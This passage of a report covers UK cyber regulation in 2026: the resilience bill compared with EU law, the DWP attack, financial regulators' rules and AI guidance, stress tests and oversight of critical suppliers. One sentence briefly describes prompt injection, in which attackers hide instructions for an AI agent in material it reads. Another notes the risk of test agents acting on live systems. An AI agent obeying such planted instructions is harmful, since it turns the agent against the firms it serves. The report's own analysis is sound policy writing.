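| Central government departments | Not covered | Not covered; review promised | Covered, with exceptions such as defence | Covered only if they supply products |
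| Status on 6 December 2026 | In force | Before Parliament | In force, through national laws | Reporting duties in force; most others start in December 2027 |

Where a fine has both a fixed sum and a percentage, the higher applies. The bill would align Britain's deadlines with those in NIS2 and set a higher percentage for fines than the directive does, although EU countries may exceed the directive's figures.

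The largest remaining difference concerns software. In the worked case, British law would apply to the supplier and its contractor, but neither the 2018 regulations nor the bill sets general security duties for the company that wrote the faulty remote-access program. Britain's nearest equivalent to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers internet-connected consumer devices, such as smart speakers. It bans easily guessed default passwords and requires manufacturers to state how long they will provide updates. One written submission on the bill, published by UK Parliament, called for closer alignment with the Cyber Resilience Act.

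That difference matters more as AI finds more flaws, because an electricity company can install a patch only if the software's maker has written one. As with the AI Act, British customers benefit from what companies do for the European market, but British authorities have no right to see the reports.

A British firm that works in both markets may have to follow several of these laws at once. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) says that the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2, data protection law and the financial sector's rules could all apply to a single AI agent, depending on what it does and where. It also warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. If the gang had tricked the contractor's own agent in this way, the contractor's security duties would have been much the same.

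### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On 26 November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, took its online services down after a cyber attack. Payments continued, and people could still use jobcentres and phone lines. The website for Universal Credit, which millions of people receive, was working again on 2 December, but online services for pensions and disability benefits were still down, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026). The department had found no evidence that customers' data had been lost, although some of the affected systems held personal data.

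There is little evidence that AI played a part. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, then said more firmly that "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reported that Downing Street kept to the more cautious wording. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, because attackers have used fast automated tools for decades. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) noted that the government had not disclosed how the attackers got in, who they were, which agency had made the assessment, or whether an AI agent had carried out the attack itself or only helped human hackers.

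The 2018 regulations do not cover the DWP, and neither does the bill. Ministers left the security of government bodies, and of IT providers under public control, to the government's own cyber strategy. MPs discussed this in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026). The DWP must still protect personal data and report breaches to the Information Commissioner. But if the attack had stopped pension payments without exposing any data, no cyber regulator could have fined the department for weak defences.

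After the attack, the Prime Minister's Office announced that the government would amend the bill to commit itself to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services. Burnham also ordered an investigation into the cause, an expert-led review of the lessons for other departments, and a rapid check of every department's defences.

Fining a government department would only move public money from one account to another, which is the best argument for leaving departments out. But a regulator could also inspect them, set deadlines for repairs and publish its findings. The written evidence that objected to the rules on critical suppliers also called the exclusion of the public sector an "accountability gap". It suggested requiring the government to report to Parliament on the public sector's cyber resilience, without giving regulators new powers over the sector.

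The government plans to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December. The Prime Minister's Office promised a "generational upgrade" to the country's defences, and Narayan said the plan would call on all organisations and businesses to share responsibility for security. The plan can direct money and set targets for departments, but it cannot impose new legal duties on companies.

### Whether stronger defences are enough

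Some evidence supports putting defences ahead of rules for AI models. According to Martin, shortly before the DWP attack the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks but stressed that the attacks did not exploit new kinds of weakness. Organisations can fix known weaknesses without waiting for those rules. AI can help, and Narayan reported that it did so in the government's two pilots, which covered 18 departments.

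The NCSC dealt with 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026. Foot Anstey's *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill* gives a figure of 204 for an earlier 12-month period, so the yearly figures do not yet show defenders losing control. However, the NCSC may have changed how it classifies incidents, and the latest count ends before it reported the rise in AI-assisted attacks.

Louis Mosley of Palantir, a software company, argues that AI models find vulnerabilities faster than defenders can deal with them. Palantir has an interest in that conclusion because it holds more than £600 million in contracts with the NHS, the Ministry of Defence and British police forces. In a related criticism of the bill, the submission that favoured alignment with the EU warned that AI would increase the speed and number of incidents, and that regulators would struggle with oversight if they were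 given more work without more specialists. The bill would let regulators charge fees to the companies they supervise, which could pay for more staff, but experienced cyber specialists are hard to recruit.

Reporting deadlines also do little to stop an attack in progress. A company that reports within 24 hours helps protect others, but its own network may already be locked. The duties also work poorly against undisclosed flaws. According to Smith, someone used OpenAI's tools in October to discover a vulnerability in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate about 70 per cent of websites use. If a criminal had found it first, even a company that installed every patch on the day it came out would have been exposed.

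For that kind of flaw, rules on models could give defenders time. A developer that must assess a model's hacking ability before release can warn the authorities and give software makers early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The head start may last only months, until open-weight models catch up, and it helps little if hospitals and power companies take longer than that to install patches. Resilience duties are therefore more urgent for most attacks seen so far, but they do not replace an early warning from the developer. The bill's main duties were not yet in force in December 2026, while developers were releasing more capable models every few months.

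## What UK financial regulators expect of individual firms

The 2018 cyber security regulations exclude banks and insurers because the financial regulators had their own rules. Since March 2025 those rules have required larger financial firms to keep their important services running through severe disruption, or restore them within a limit each firm sets. Regulators can fine a senior manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps. As of 6 December 2026, no binding rule dealt specifically with AI-driven attacks. The authorities issued a warning in May 2026 and recommended practices in November. Neither created a legal duty, but supervisors can use both to judge whether a firm is meeting its existing duties.

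### Important services and impact tolerances

The operational resilience rules of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took effect in March 2022, and firms had three years to comply in full. They cover banks, building societies, insurers, payment companies, stock exchanges and the largest investment firms. Many smaller firms, such as financial advisers, have only general duties to manage their risks.

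A firm must first identify its important business services. These are services it provides to people outside the firm that, if disrupted, could cause customers intolerable harm, endanger the firm or threaten the financial system. Making payments for customers usually qualifies. The firm must then work out which people, computers, buildings and suppliers each service depends on.

For each service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption it may allow and must include a length of time. It must base this limit on the harm a longer interruption would cause, so a bank can't choose five days just because its backups take five days to restore. The firm must test whether it could stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios, fix the weaknesses it finds, and keep a written self-assessment that supervisors can ask to see.

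Measuring a disruption by time alone can be misleading. If a bank restores 95 per cent of its payments within a day, the remaining 5 per cent could include most house purchases. In October 2025 the regulators published practices they had seen at large firms, and Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that the most mature firms also measured disruption by the value and volume of transactions. FIN's *Regulators publish guidance on cyber response and recovery* (2025) reports that the regulators hoped boards would use the publication to ask how sure they were of staying within tolerance, and whether the firm had a clear plan to rebuild its systems and data after an attack.

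AI affects these rules mainly by changing which scenarios count as "severe but plausible". In 2022 a bank might have treated an attack that exploited a new flaw within hours as too unlikely to plan for, but it would struggle to defend that choice now. The duty to stay within tolerance has therefore become harder to meet, although regulators have not amended it.

However, a firm should generally not restore a service on time if doing so would increase the risk to its customers or the financial system, for example by sending corrupted payment records to other banks.

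### Responsibility for suppliers

A firm that hires another company to run part of its business remains responsible for the result. Before entering an important outsourcing arrangement, it must assess the risks and notify its regulator. The contract should let the firm and the regulator obtain information and inspect the supplier's work. The firm also needs a plan to continue the service if the supplier fails, and to leave the contract.

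These rules matter for cyber security because attackers often get in through suppliers. More than 40 per cent of the cyber incidents firms reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party, according to Investment Executive. But a small bank has little bargaining power with a large cloud company and may have to accept its standard contract. The bank still has to meet its own duties even if the Treasury designates the supplier as a critical third party.

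### The personal accountability of senior managers

Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, a firm's most senior managers need a regulator's approval and a written statement of their responsibilities. Grant Thornton says cyber security is usually the responsibility of the chief operations officer (SMF24). A successful attack does not by itself make that manager liable. To fine or ban the manager, the regulator must show that the firm broke a rule in the manager's area and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken.

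UK regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022 over its failed move to a new computer system in 2018. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its main IT supplier properly. No attacker was involved, but the same reasoning would apply to a manager who accepted a supplier's assurances about patching without checking them.

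AI makes it harder to decide which tasks a responsible manager should do personally. A common safeguard is to have a human approve each important decision an AI system makes. Executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board questioned this safeguard in May 2026 and suggested that keeping overall accountability mattered more (Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). If a defensive AI agent must disconnect an infected server within seconds, waiting for approval could take too long. The manager can still decide beforehand which servers the agent may disconnect and who can overrule it.

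In October 2026 the regulators proposed significantly reducing the number of roles that need enhanced checks, according to the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026). They said they aimed to support economic growth.

### Reporting incidents from March 2027

Firms must already tell their regulators promptly about serious incidents. This requirement comes from broad duties of openness, so firms judge for themselves what is serious and how much to report. The PRA and FCA published more standardised reporting rules in March 2026, which take effect on 18 March 2027.

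The PRA expects firms to report operational incidents that endanger their safety and soundness, the protection of insurance policyholders or financial stability, according to the Bank of England's *SS1/26* (2026). This applies whether the cause is an attack, a faulty update or a power cut. A firm sends an initial report, then an update after each significant change. A new root cause or a worsening impact could require an update, according to PillarIQ's *SS1/26*. The final report is due within 30 working days of the incident's resolution, or 60 if 30 is impracticable, according to the summary of the rules in reg-monitoring's *Live Updates*.

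Firms must still meet the older duty of openness as well as file the new reports. A bank that finds an intruder who has not yet disrupted anything may therefore have to tell the PRA, even if the incident falls below the new reporting threshold.

Mark Francis, an FCA director, said the changes gave firms "clearer rules and practical guidance to better manage disruption", according to City AM's *FCA tightens cyber reporting rules as UK firms face rising risk*. The changes should also help regulators notice when several firms report the same flaw in the same supplier. They will add little to what regulators know about the use of AI in attacks, because victims can rarely tell what tools the attackers used.

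### The joint statement of 15 May 2026

The Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury said in a joint statement on the FCA website after the Mythos disclosure that the cyber abilities of current frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at greater speed and lower cost. AISI's tests support this claim for finding flaws, but they are weaker evidence about attacks on well-defended networks.

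The authorities asked firms to act in five areas. The last column of the table gives the existing duty most closely related to each request.

| Area | What the authorities asked for | Related binding duty |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and strategy | Boards that understand the risk; spending that reflects it, including on systems their makers no longer support; suitable insurance | Senior managers' duty to take reasonable steps |
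| Vulnerabilities | Ranking and fixing flaws faster, more often and in larger numbers, with automation where appropriate | General duty to manage risks |
| Third parties | Knowing what outside software the firm uses, including open-source software, and being ready to fix many flaws that others find | Outsourcing rules |
| Protection | Tight control over access, networks and data; considering AI-enabled defences | General duty to manage risks; data protection law |
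| Response and recovery | Quick recovery; reading the practices of October 2025 | Duty to stay within impact tolerances |

Most of this advice was familiar. The request about vulnerabilities was the most demanding, because it asked firms to handle more of them and to do so faster. A bank's process may work well for 20 urgent patches a month but fail at 200. The authorities also asked firms to limit the operational risks of faster patching.

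According to a footnote, the statement was not meant to introduce new expectations. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) called it a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. Another law firm, DAC Beachcroft, concluded that basic security once considered adequate could quickly become insufficient. Both readings are consistent with the footnote, because an existing duty to take reasonable precautions requires firms to do more as the danger grows.

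### The effective practices of 19 November 2026

The Bank, PRA and FCA gave more detail six months later in a set of "effective practices" on AI and cyber risk. The regulators wrote that advanced AI could let attackers exploit flaws within hours or days rather than weeks or months, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026).

The main change is a move from vulnerability management to "exposure management". Traditionally, a firm scans its systems from time to time, lists the software flaws and patches them. Under exposure management, it looks continuously for anything an attacker could use, including mistakes a patch won't correct, such as a database accidentally opened to the internet. The regulators recommend starting with the systems that face the outside world and working inwards.

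They also encourage automatic patching where feasible, and especially hot patching, which updates software without interrupting the service. Hot patching could remove one of the main reasons for delay, since banks often wait for a quiet weekend to restart a payment system. But not all software supports it, and a hot patch can still contain a mistake.

Firms may use AI to look for weaknesses, with precautions. The same model can give different answers when it examines the same system twice, so one clean scan is weak evidence that the system is secure, and someone has to check the flaws the model reports. The regulators warned that access to advanced AI "does not automatically create or enhance effective cyber defence". Human oversight must be "capable of changing outcomes", so it is not enough for a reviewer to approve hundreds of alerts an hour without time to read them.

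The practices shift boards' attention from how controls are designed to how well they work. For example, directors should ask for evidence that staff have isolated the bank's payment system from the rest of its network under realistic conditions, rather than rely on a diagram showing that it can be done.

The regulators published draft guidance on cyber risk in general on the same day as the AI practices. According to *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026), the draft explains how existing rules apply to cyber security and adds no new ones. It is most relevant to banks, building societies and insurers, and also to payment companies and investment exchanges. Firms can comment on it until 26 February 2027. The AI practices are outside that consultation and are not part of the regulators' formal expectations. The regulators can therefore revise them quickly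 as models improve, but firms have had no formal chance to object to them.

| Text | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Operational resilience rules | Binding, with full compliance required since 31 March 2025 |
| Incident-reporting rules | Final, and binding from 18 March 2027 |
| Joint statement of 15 May 2026 | Guidance on existing duties, with no new expectations |
| Effective practices on AI, 19 November 2026 | Non-binding, and not open to consultation |
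| Draft cyber guidance, 19 November 2026 | Proposed, with comments due by 26 February 2027 |

### How non-binding guidance still counts

To fine a firm, a regulator has to prove that the firm broke a rule, not merely that it ignored guidance. But many financial rules use general terms such as "reasonable", "effective" or "plausible", and guidance affects what those terms mean in practice.

This usually happens in supervision, long before any fine. A supervisor might ask a bank how its patching compares with the November practices. If the bank does something different, it can explain why its approach works equally well. If the answer is poor, the supervisor can ask for improvements, order an independent review at the bank's expense or restrict part of its business. The PRA can also make a bank hold more capital against its operational risks, which is expensive, so most firms would rather follow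 the guidance than risk these measures.

In enforcement cases, guidance helps show what a firm could have known. A warning from outside the regulator can do the same, as in the FCA's case against Tesco Bank. In 2016 criminals used fraudulent debit card payments to take £2.26 million from the bank's customers. Visa had warned its members about that type of fraud a year earlier, and Tesco Bank had blocked it on credit cards but not on debit cards. Visa's warning created no duty under the FCA's rules, but it made the attack foreseeable, and in 2018 the FCA fined the bank £16.4 million for failing to use due skill, care and diligence. After May 2026, a bank that loses its payment service to a fast AI-driven attack will struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

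Following FCA guidance can also protect a firm, because the FCA's policy is not to take action against a firm for conduct that followed its guidance. That protection may be weaker for the AI practices than for the cyber guidance once it is final, because the regulators deliberately kept the AI practices separate from their formal expectations.

In October, the FCA took a similar approach to decentralised finance, which replaces some financial intermediaries with software. Its draft guidance tells firms what they "should" assess before using such systems. *FCA GC26/7 DeFi Guidance*, a commentary by crypto research regulation lab (2026), observed that a firm might have to reconsider a product that no rule banned because it could not show enough control over the underlying technology.

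### What the 2026 survey found

The Bank and the FCA have surveyed the use of AI in British finance four times, most recently in 2026. Third-party AI was present in 53 per cent of the systems that firms rated as highly important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). In the 2024 survey, third parties supplied about a third of all AI uses. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the newer one covers only important systems, but they suggest that firms use third-party AI for important work as well as minor tasks.

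That makes the outsourcing rules harder to apply. A bank can inspect a supplier's offices and read its audit reports, but it usually can't examine the weights of a closed model or predict how an update will change the model's behaviour. Wraight also reports that techUK, an industry association, sees sovereignty over AI as resting on control and choice. For a bank, choice would mean being able to switch an important system to another model, and staff would have to test the replacement on the bank's own work before they need it.

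Firms seem to take the threat seriously. Financial News reports that 88 per cent of respondents to a survey by the two regulators expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Sixty-four per cent said that management attention had increased most for patching and vulnerability management as a result. But more attention may not mean faster patching, and these answers don't measure how many days firms take to install a patch.

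Other evidence suggests that many firms are struggling. The FCA warned that firms' existing controls could not keep up with the risks AI creates or exposes (Hodge (2026), in *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with*). On 2 September it published observations from firms using frontier models in cyber defence. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that these firms were getting better at finding and analysing weaknesses, but that much depended on the "harness", meaning the controls and processes around the model. Finding more flaws can also create a backlog. If a new AI tool finds 150 flaws a week and a team can fix only 100, the backlog will reach 2,600 after a year.

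The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, which draws on simulated attacks against financial firms, found basic gaps in their defences that it called "foundational". In October 2026, firms reported more cyber incidents to the FCA than in any month but one of the previous five years. AI may have contributed, but the total includes incidents of every kind, and greater awareness may have led firms to report more of them.

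### A worked case: a bank that patches in 14 days

Suppose a bank installs critical patches within 14 days of their release, the limit the Cyber Essentials scheme has long used. Attackers who use AI can exploit the flaw six hours after a patch makes it public. The bank has set an impact tolerance of 24 hours for its payment service.

The 14-day limit covers how long a known flaw stays open, while the 24-hour impact tolerance runs only from when customers lose the payment service. Slow patching therefore doesn't breach the tolerance by itself. The bank still has to improve both its patching and its recovery, because fast patching doesn't guarantee that the service will be restored quickly.

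With its present process, the bank is exposed to each critical flaw for:

(14 × 24) − 6 = 330 hours

If six such flaws a year affect its payment systems, and the periods do not overlap, the total is:

6 × 330 = 1,980 hours, or about 82 days

Attackers would have a known way in for more than a fifth of the year. If the bank installed critical patches within 24 hours, the total would fall to:

6 × (24 − 6) = 108 hours, or four and a half days

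That is a great improvement, but attackers would still be faster than the bank. It therefore needs a temporary defence for internet-facing systems that takes effect within six hours, such as switching off the vulnerable feature or blocking outside connections to it. Staff need authority to do this at night without waiting for a committee. The bank must also know which systems contain the faulty software, and finding out can take days without an up-to-date inventory.

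None of this stops an attacker who uses a flaw before a patch exists. The bank must therefore assume that an attacker will eventually get in and stop the payment service. Its first recovery test in the table takes 38 hours.

| Step after the service fails | First test | After improvements | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | 3 hours | 1 hour | Continuous monitoring |
| Isolate infected systems | 4 hours | 2 hours | Staff can act without further approval |
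| Rebuild and patch the servers | 12 hours | 7 hours | Clean copies stored offline; automated rebuilding |
| Restore and check payment data | 14 hours | 8 hours | Protected backups; the most urgent payments come first |
| Reconnect and clear the backlog | 5 hours | 4 hours | Rehearsals with other payment companies |
| **Total** | **38 hours** | **22 hours** | |

Slow patching causes a further problem. If the bank restores the service without closing the flaw, attackers could break in again six hours later. If it spends 14 days testing the patch first, the service will be down for far longer than 24 hours. The bank must therefore be able to test an emergency patch in hours, or have a safe temporary fix.

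Banks test patches because a faulty one can crash their systems. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. A bank can reduce this risk by installing a patch on a few machines first and keeping a quick way to reverse it. Hot patching, which updates software without restarting it, would help where the software supports it.

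The bank set its tolerance at 24 hours because a longer interruption would do intolerable harm. Its slow recovery does not change that, so the bank should not raise the tolerance to 38 hours. It could instead give customers another way to make urgent payments while the main service is down, as long as that alternative does not depend on the same infected systems.

If the 38-hour test used a severe but plausible scenario, the bank is already breaking a binding rule, even without an attack. It should tell its supervisors and agree a date for fixing the weakness. The chief operations officer should record what they asked for, what the board decided to fund and how the next test went. If a supplier runs the payment software, the bank needs the same speed from the supplier and should take part in its tests, because a promise in the contract won't restore the service.

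The November practices would help the bank with most of these changes, but they set no deadline for a patch. The legal pressure comes from the operational resilience rules, because 38 hours exceeds the bank's tolerance, while 22 hours is within it.

### Whether guidance is enough

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance, which it said could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on what senior managers must do to satisfy the regulator. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice, but managers must still decide what is enough in their own firm.

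Others complain that the practices are vague. Two banks with very different defences could both claim to patch "where feasible" and to have "meaningful" oversight. The commentary on the FCA's decentralised finance guidance noted a related gap, because the FCA was clearer about what a firm should be able to show beforehand than about what happens if the firm does everything reasonable and customers still lose access. A bank hit by an unusually fast AI-driven attack would face the same uncertainty.

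Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, replied in November that "our response shouldn't always be more rules" and that firms had asked for clarity about what good cyber resilience looks like. Officials have made a similar argument for at least a decade. Norton Rose Fulbright quotes one official who warned that fixed cyber standards were "likely to become outmoded and ineffective" and promised action against firms that prepared badly.

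The 14-day patching limit supports the UK regulators' choice to avoid detailed technical rules. The limit made sense when attackers needed weeks to exploit a flaw, but a bank could now meet it and still be exposed for most of that time. A 24-hour limit might also push banks into installing updates they had not tested. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) puts much more detail into binding law, but British firms already have one strict requirement in their impact tolerances, which do not become outdated when attackers change their methods.

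The criticism is stronger for firms that have no impact tolerances. A small investment adviser holds sensitive data and may use the same software as a bank, but it has little to follow beyond general rules and non-binding guidance. Clearer minimum standards would help it more than advice the regulators drew mainly from large firms. These standards could be modest, such as keeping tested offline backups and a list of all internet-facing systems, and would not need rewriting for each new AI model.

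A bank also can't learn from guidance how many of its competitors depend on the same supplier. The regulators acknowledged in November that AI-related attacks could threaten financial stability if they hit resources that many firms share. Each bank might have a sound plan to switch to the same alternative supplier, which would then have too little capacity for all of them.

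## How UK authorities test and protect the financial system as a whole

Banks that are safe individually can still fail together, because they depend on the same software, suppliers and payment systems. The Bank of England therefore tests how the whole financial system would cope with an attack, and its 2027 stress test will include a scenario involving frontier AI. Since July 2026 the Bank, the PRA and the FCA have also overseen some of the system's most important suppliers directly. On 6 December 2026 they oversaw nine, none of which was a specialist AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

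### Why safe firms do not make a safe system

In the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024), the regulators accept that the financial system as a whole may not be resilient even if individual firms are. One reason is that firms that share a supplier can fail at the same time.

Suppose five banks each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing their payment service on any given day. If the causes are unrelated, the probability that all five lose it on the same day is:

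(1/1,000)^5 = 1 in 1,000,000,000,000,000

If the only cause is a failure at a cloud provider that all five banks use, the probability is one in a thousand, or about once every three years. Each bank's own record would look the same in both cases, so a supervisor who examined the banks one at a time could not tell which case applied.

Real banks fall between these extremes. They have some systems of their own, but they also buy from many of the same companies. In January 2023 a ransomware attack on ION, which sells trading software, forced banks and brokers in several countries to process derivatives trades by hand.

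AI is adding another shared dependence. The survey that Wraight reported found third-party AI in just over half of the systems that firms rated as highly important. If many of those systems use the same few models, one outage could affect them all. Banks that use the same model to look for flaws may also all miss the same ones.

A disruption can spread to banks that the attackers never touched. If Bank A cannot send £500 million it owes Bank B, Bank B may be unable to pay Bank C on time. Other banks may disconnect from Bank A to avoid infection, which is sensible for each of them but leaves more payments stuck. Customers cannot see which banks the attackers have reached, so they may withdraw money from healthy ones too. A bank can therefore run short of cash even if its loans are sound and nobody has stolen anything.

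### The Financial Policy Committee

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for risks to the system as a whole. The governor chairs it, and its members include the FCA's chief executive and several outside experts. It publishes its judgements twice a year in the *Financial Stability Report*.

In July 2026 the committee judged that advances in frontier AI since December had significantly increased the risks to financial stability from cyber attacks and operational failures, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). It was concerned that models could exploit software flaws "at greater scale and over multiple stages". It urged firms to act on the joint statement of 15 May (MLex, *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns*, 2026). UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, took this to mean that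 AI could change the speed, scale and economics of a familiar risk.

Banks and investors were already worried about that risk. Liz Oakes, a member of the committee, said in a speech that participants in a twice-yearly Bank survey have consistently named a cyber attack as one of the largest threats to the financial system and one of the hardest for firms to manage.

The committee's strongest powers are poorly suited to cyber attacks. It can give the PRA and FCA binding directions only on certain subjects, such as how much capital banks must hold and how much they may lend against homes. On cyber security it can make recommendations, and the two regulators must follow them or publicly explain why they have not.

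The committee has also set an impact tolerance for the system, under which banks should be able to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due. This can be stricter than a bank's own tolerance. A bank with a 24-hour tolerance could lose its payment service at noon and restore it the next morning without exceeding that tolerance, but a customer due to buy a house that afternoon would have missed the payment deadline.

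### Simulated attacks on individual banks

Under a scheme called CBEST, specialists attack a financial firm's real systems with the firm's permission. The regulators use it mainly for large firms whose failure would harm others. A test takes months and has four stages:

1. The firm and its regulator agree which important services to test. Only a few people at the firm know about the test, so its defenders react as they would to a real attack.
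2. A threat intelligence company studies which criminals or hostile states might target the firm, and writes realistic scenarios based on their methods.
3. Testers carry out the attacks on the firm's live systems, with precautions to avoid harming customers.
4. The firm and its regulator review the results and agree a plan for repairs.

The Bank is updating CBEST to reflect attackers' changing capabilities, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). But the threat intelligence may be several months old by the time the testers attack, and open-weight models may by then have caught up with the closed models that were available when it was gathered.

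The testers may also need to use AI agents, because real attackers do. That would be risky on live systems, as AISI's July 2026 incident showed, so a bank would need strict limits on what an agent could reach and a quick way to stop it.

Each CBEST test covers one firm. If testers find the same flaw at five banks, the regulators can warn the rest of the industry, but the tests do not show what would happen if attackers exploited that flaw at all five on the same day.

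### The 2027 stress test and the December exercise

In its Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST), the Bank of England gives firms a description of a severe disruption and asks how they would respond. It can then compare their answers to see whether their plans would work together. The test does not involve attacks on real systems.

Suppose five banks each have an impact tolerance of 24 hours and plan to restore their payment service in 20 hours with help from the same recovery specialists. If all five services fail at once and the specialists can help only two banks at a time, the first two banks recover after 20 hours, the next two after 40 and the last after 60. A supervisor reading each plan separately would find it adequate, but three of the five banks would exceed their tolerance.

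An earlier test, in 2022, simulated an attack that corrupted payment data. The test led the FPC to accept that missing the end-of-day deadline may sometimes do less harm than restarting payments with unreliable data.

The Bank of England announced the AI scenario for 2027 in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November. Business Quarter reported that the test will examine how individual firms and the wider sector would respond to an AI-related disruption and restore their services, and the consequences for financial stability. The scenario will be most useful if it includes events that AI makes more likely, such as attacks on many firms at once, or an attacker returning with a new exploit soon after a bank has fixed the first vulnerability. However, the Bank has to write the scenario well before it publishes any findings, and AI models will improve in the meantime.

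The Bank also planned an exercise for December 2026 on how the financial authorities would coordinate if several cyber incidents involving frontier AI happened at once. Unlike the stress test, which covers firms' decisions, the exercise covers decisions by officials, who might have to agree whether to suspend a market, what to tell the public and which victims the NCSC should help first. Banks might not get priority if hospitals were attacked on the same day.

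Two months earlier, the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, where firms and authorities jointly prepare for disruption, had simulated a failure at a global cloud provider. Andrew Bailey has also urged the G20 countries to prepare for disruption at several institutions at once, according to SC Media UK's *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI poses risks to financial infrastructure*.

### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

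A stress test may show that many banks depend on one cloud provider, but the banks cannot make that provider more reliable by themselves. According to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), the FPC concluded in 2021 that reliance on a few suppliers could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly. Parliament created the powers for this oversight in 2023, and the first oversight began on 13 July 2026.

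The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate as critical third parties, usually on the regulators' recommendation. It may designate a supplier only if it believes a failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system. It must consider how important those services are to essential activities, and how many and what kinds of firms use them. The regulators also consider how easily customers could replace the supplier, according to PwC's *Regulators set out final rules for critical third parties*.

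The Treasury expects each decision to take about six months, including about three months for the supplier to make its case. Parliament does not debate or approve the designation.

The government's press release *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* named the first four suppliers in July. The Treasury added five more on 17 November, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

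| Supplier | Announced | Main service to financial firms |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | July 2026 | Cloud computing |
| Google Cloud | July 2026 | Cloud computing |
| Microsoft | July 2026 | Cloud computing |
| Oracle | July 2026 | Cloud computing and databases |
| BlackRock | November 2026 | Aladdin, software for managing investments |
| Bloomberg | November 2026 | Market data and trading tools |
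| Bottomline | November 2026 | Payment software |
| Broadridge | November 2026 | Trade processing and investor communications |
| Form3 | November 2026 | Payment processing for banks |

The Treasury has designated a particular legal entity in each group, and the regulators oversee only the services whose failure could threaten the financial system. They do not oversee Amazon's online shop, for example. The government expects the number of designated suppliers to stay small.

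The rules in the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024) took effect in January 2025 and apply to each supplier once its designation begins. For the services that matter to the financial system, a supplier must:

- manage risks from cyber attacks, software changes and its own suppliers
- identify the people, technology and other companies that each service depends on
- set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each service
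- test whether it could continue the service in severe but plausible scenarios, and rehearse its incident plans
- give the regulators a self-assessment within three months of designation, and a further one every year
- report serious incidents to the regulators and the affected firms.

The regulators can demand information, order an independent review, and direct a supplier to do or stop doing something. If a supplier breaks the rules, they can criticise it publicly or restrict the services it provides to financial firms, but they cannot fine it. Their strongest sanction would be hard to use, because banning a large cloud provider from serving banks would cause the disruption the regime is meant to prevent, so directing the provider to fix a specific weakness is more practical.

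A supplier's limits may also not match those of its customers. The regulators originally expected suppliers to consider banks' impact tolerances when setting their own maximum level of disruption, but dropped this expectation after consulting the industry. A bank that must restore payments within 24 hours may therefore depend on a supplier that has set itself a longer limit.

Banks therefore still need their own contingency plans, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The regulators do not consider a designated supplier inherently safer than a competitor.

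### Could an AI developer be designated?

The House of Commons Treasury Committee welcomed the first designations but said the government might need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). The legal test would allow this because it depends on how important a supplier's services are, not on the technology behind them.

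A developer might meet the test if several large banks used its model to detect fraud, since an outage could force the banks to delay payments or let them through unchecked. The regulators' definition of disruption also covers a service that does not work as intended. A faulty update that made the model block thousands of legitimate payments could therefore count, even if the model stayed online.

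The survey of third-party AI does not show that any developer has reached this point, because its figure of 53 per cent covers AI from every outside supplier. The Treasury would need to know how many firms depended on one developer for the same kind of work. AI models may also be easier to switch than cloud services, since a bank can often replace one company's model with another's more quickly than it can move its databases. But the US government could restrict several American developers at once, as it showed in 2026, so a second American model may be a poor backup.

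The regulators can already reach some developers indirectly. Many banks use AI models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a designated supplier must manage the risks from any company essential to one of its critical services. If a developer's model became essential to such a service, a designated cloud provider would have to examine the developer's resilience. Designating the developer itself would give the regulators direct powers, but only over the services that banks buy, not over criminals' misuse of its models.

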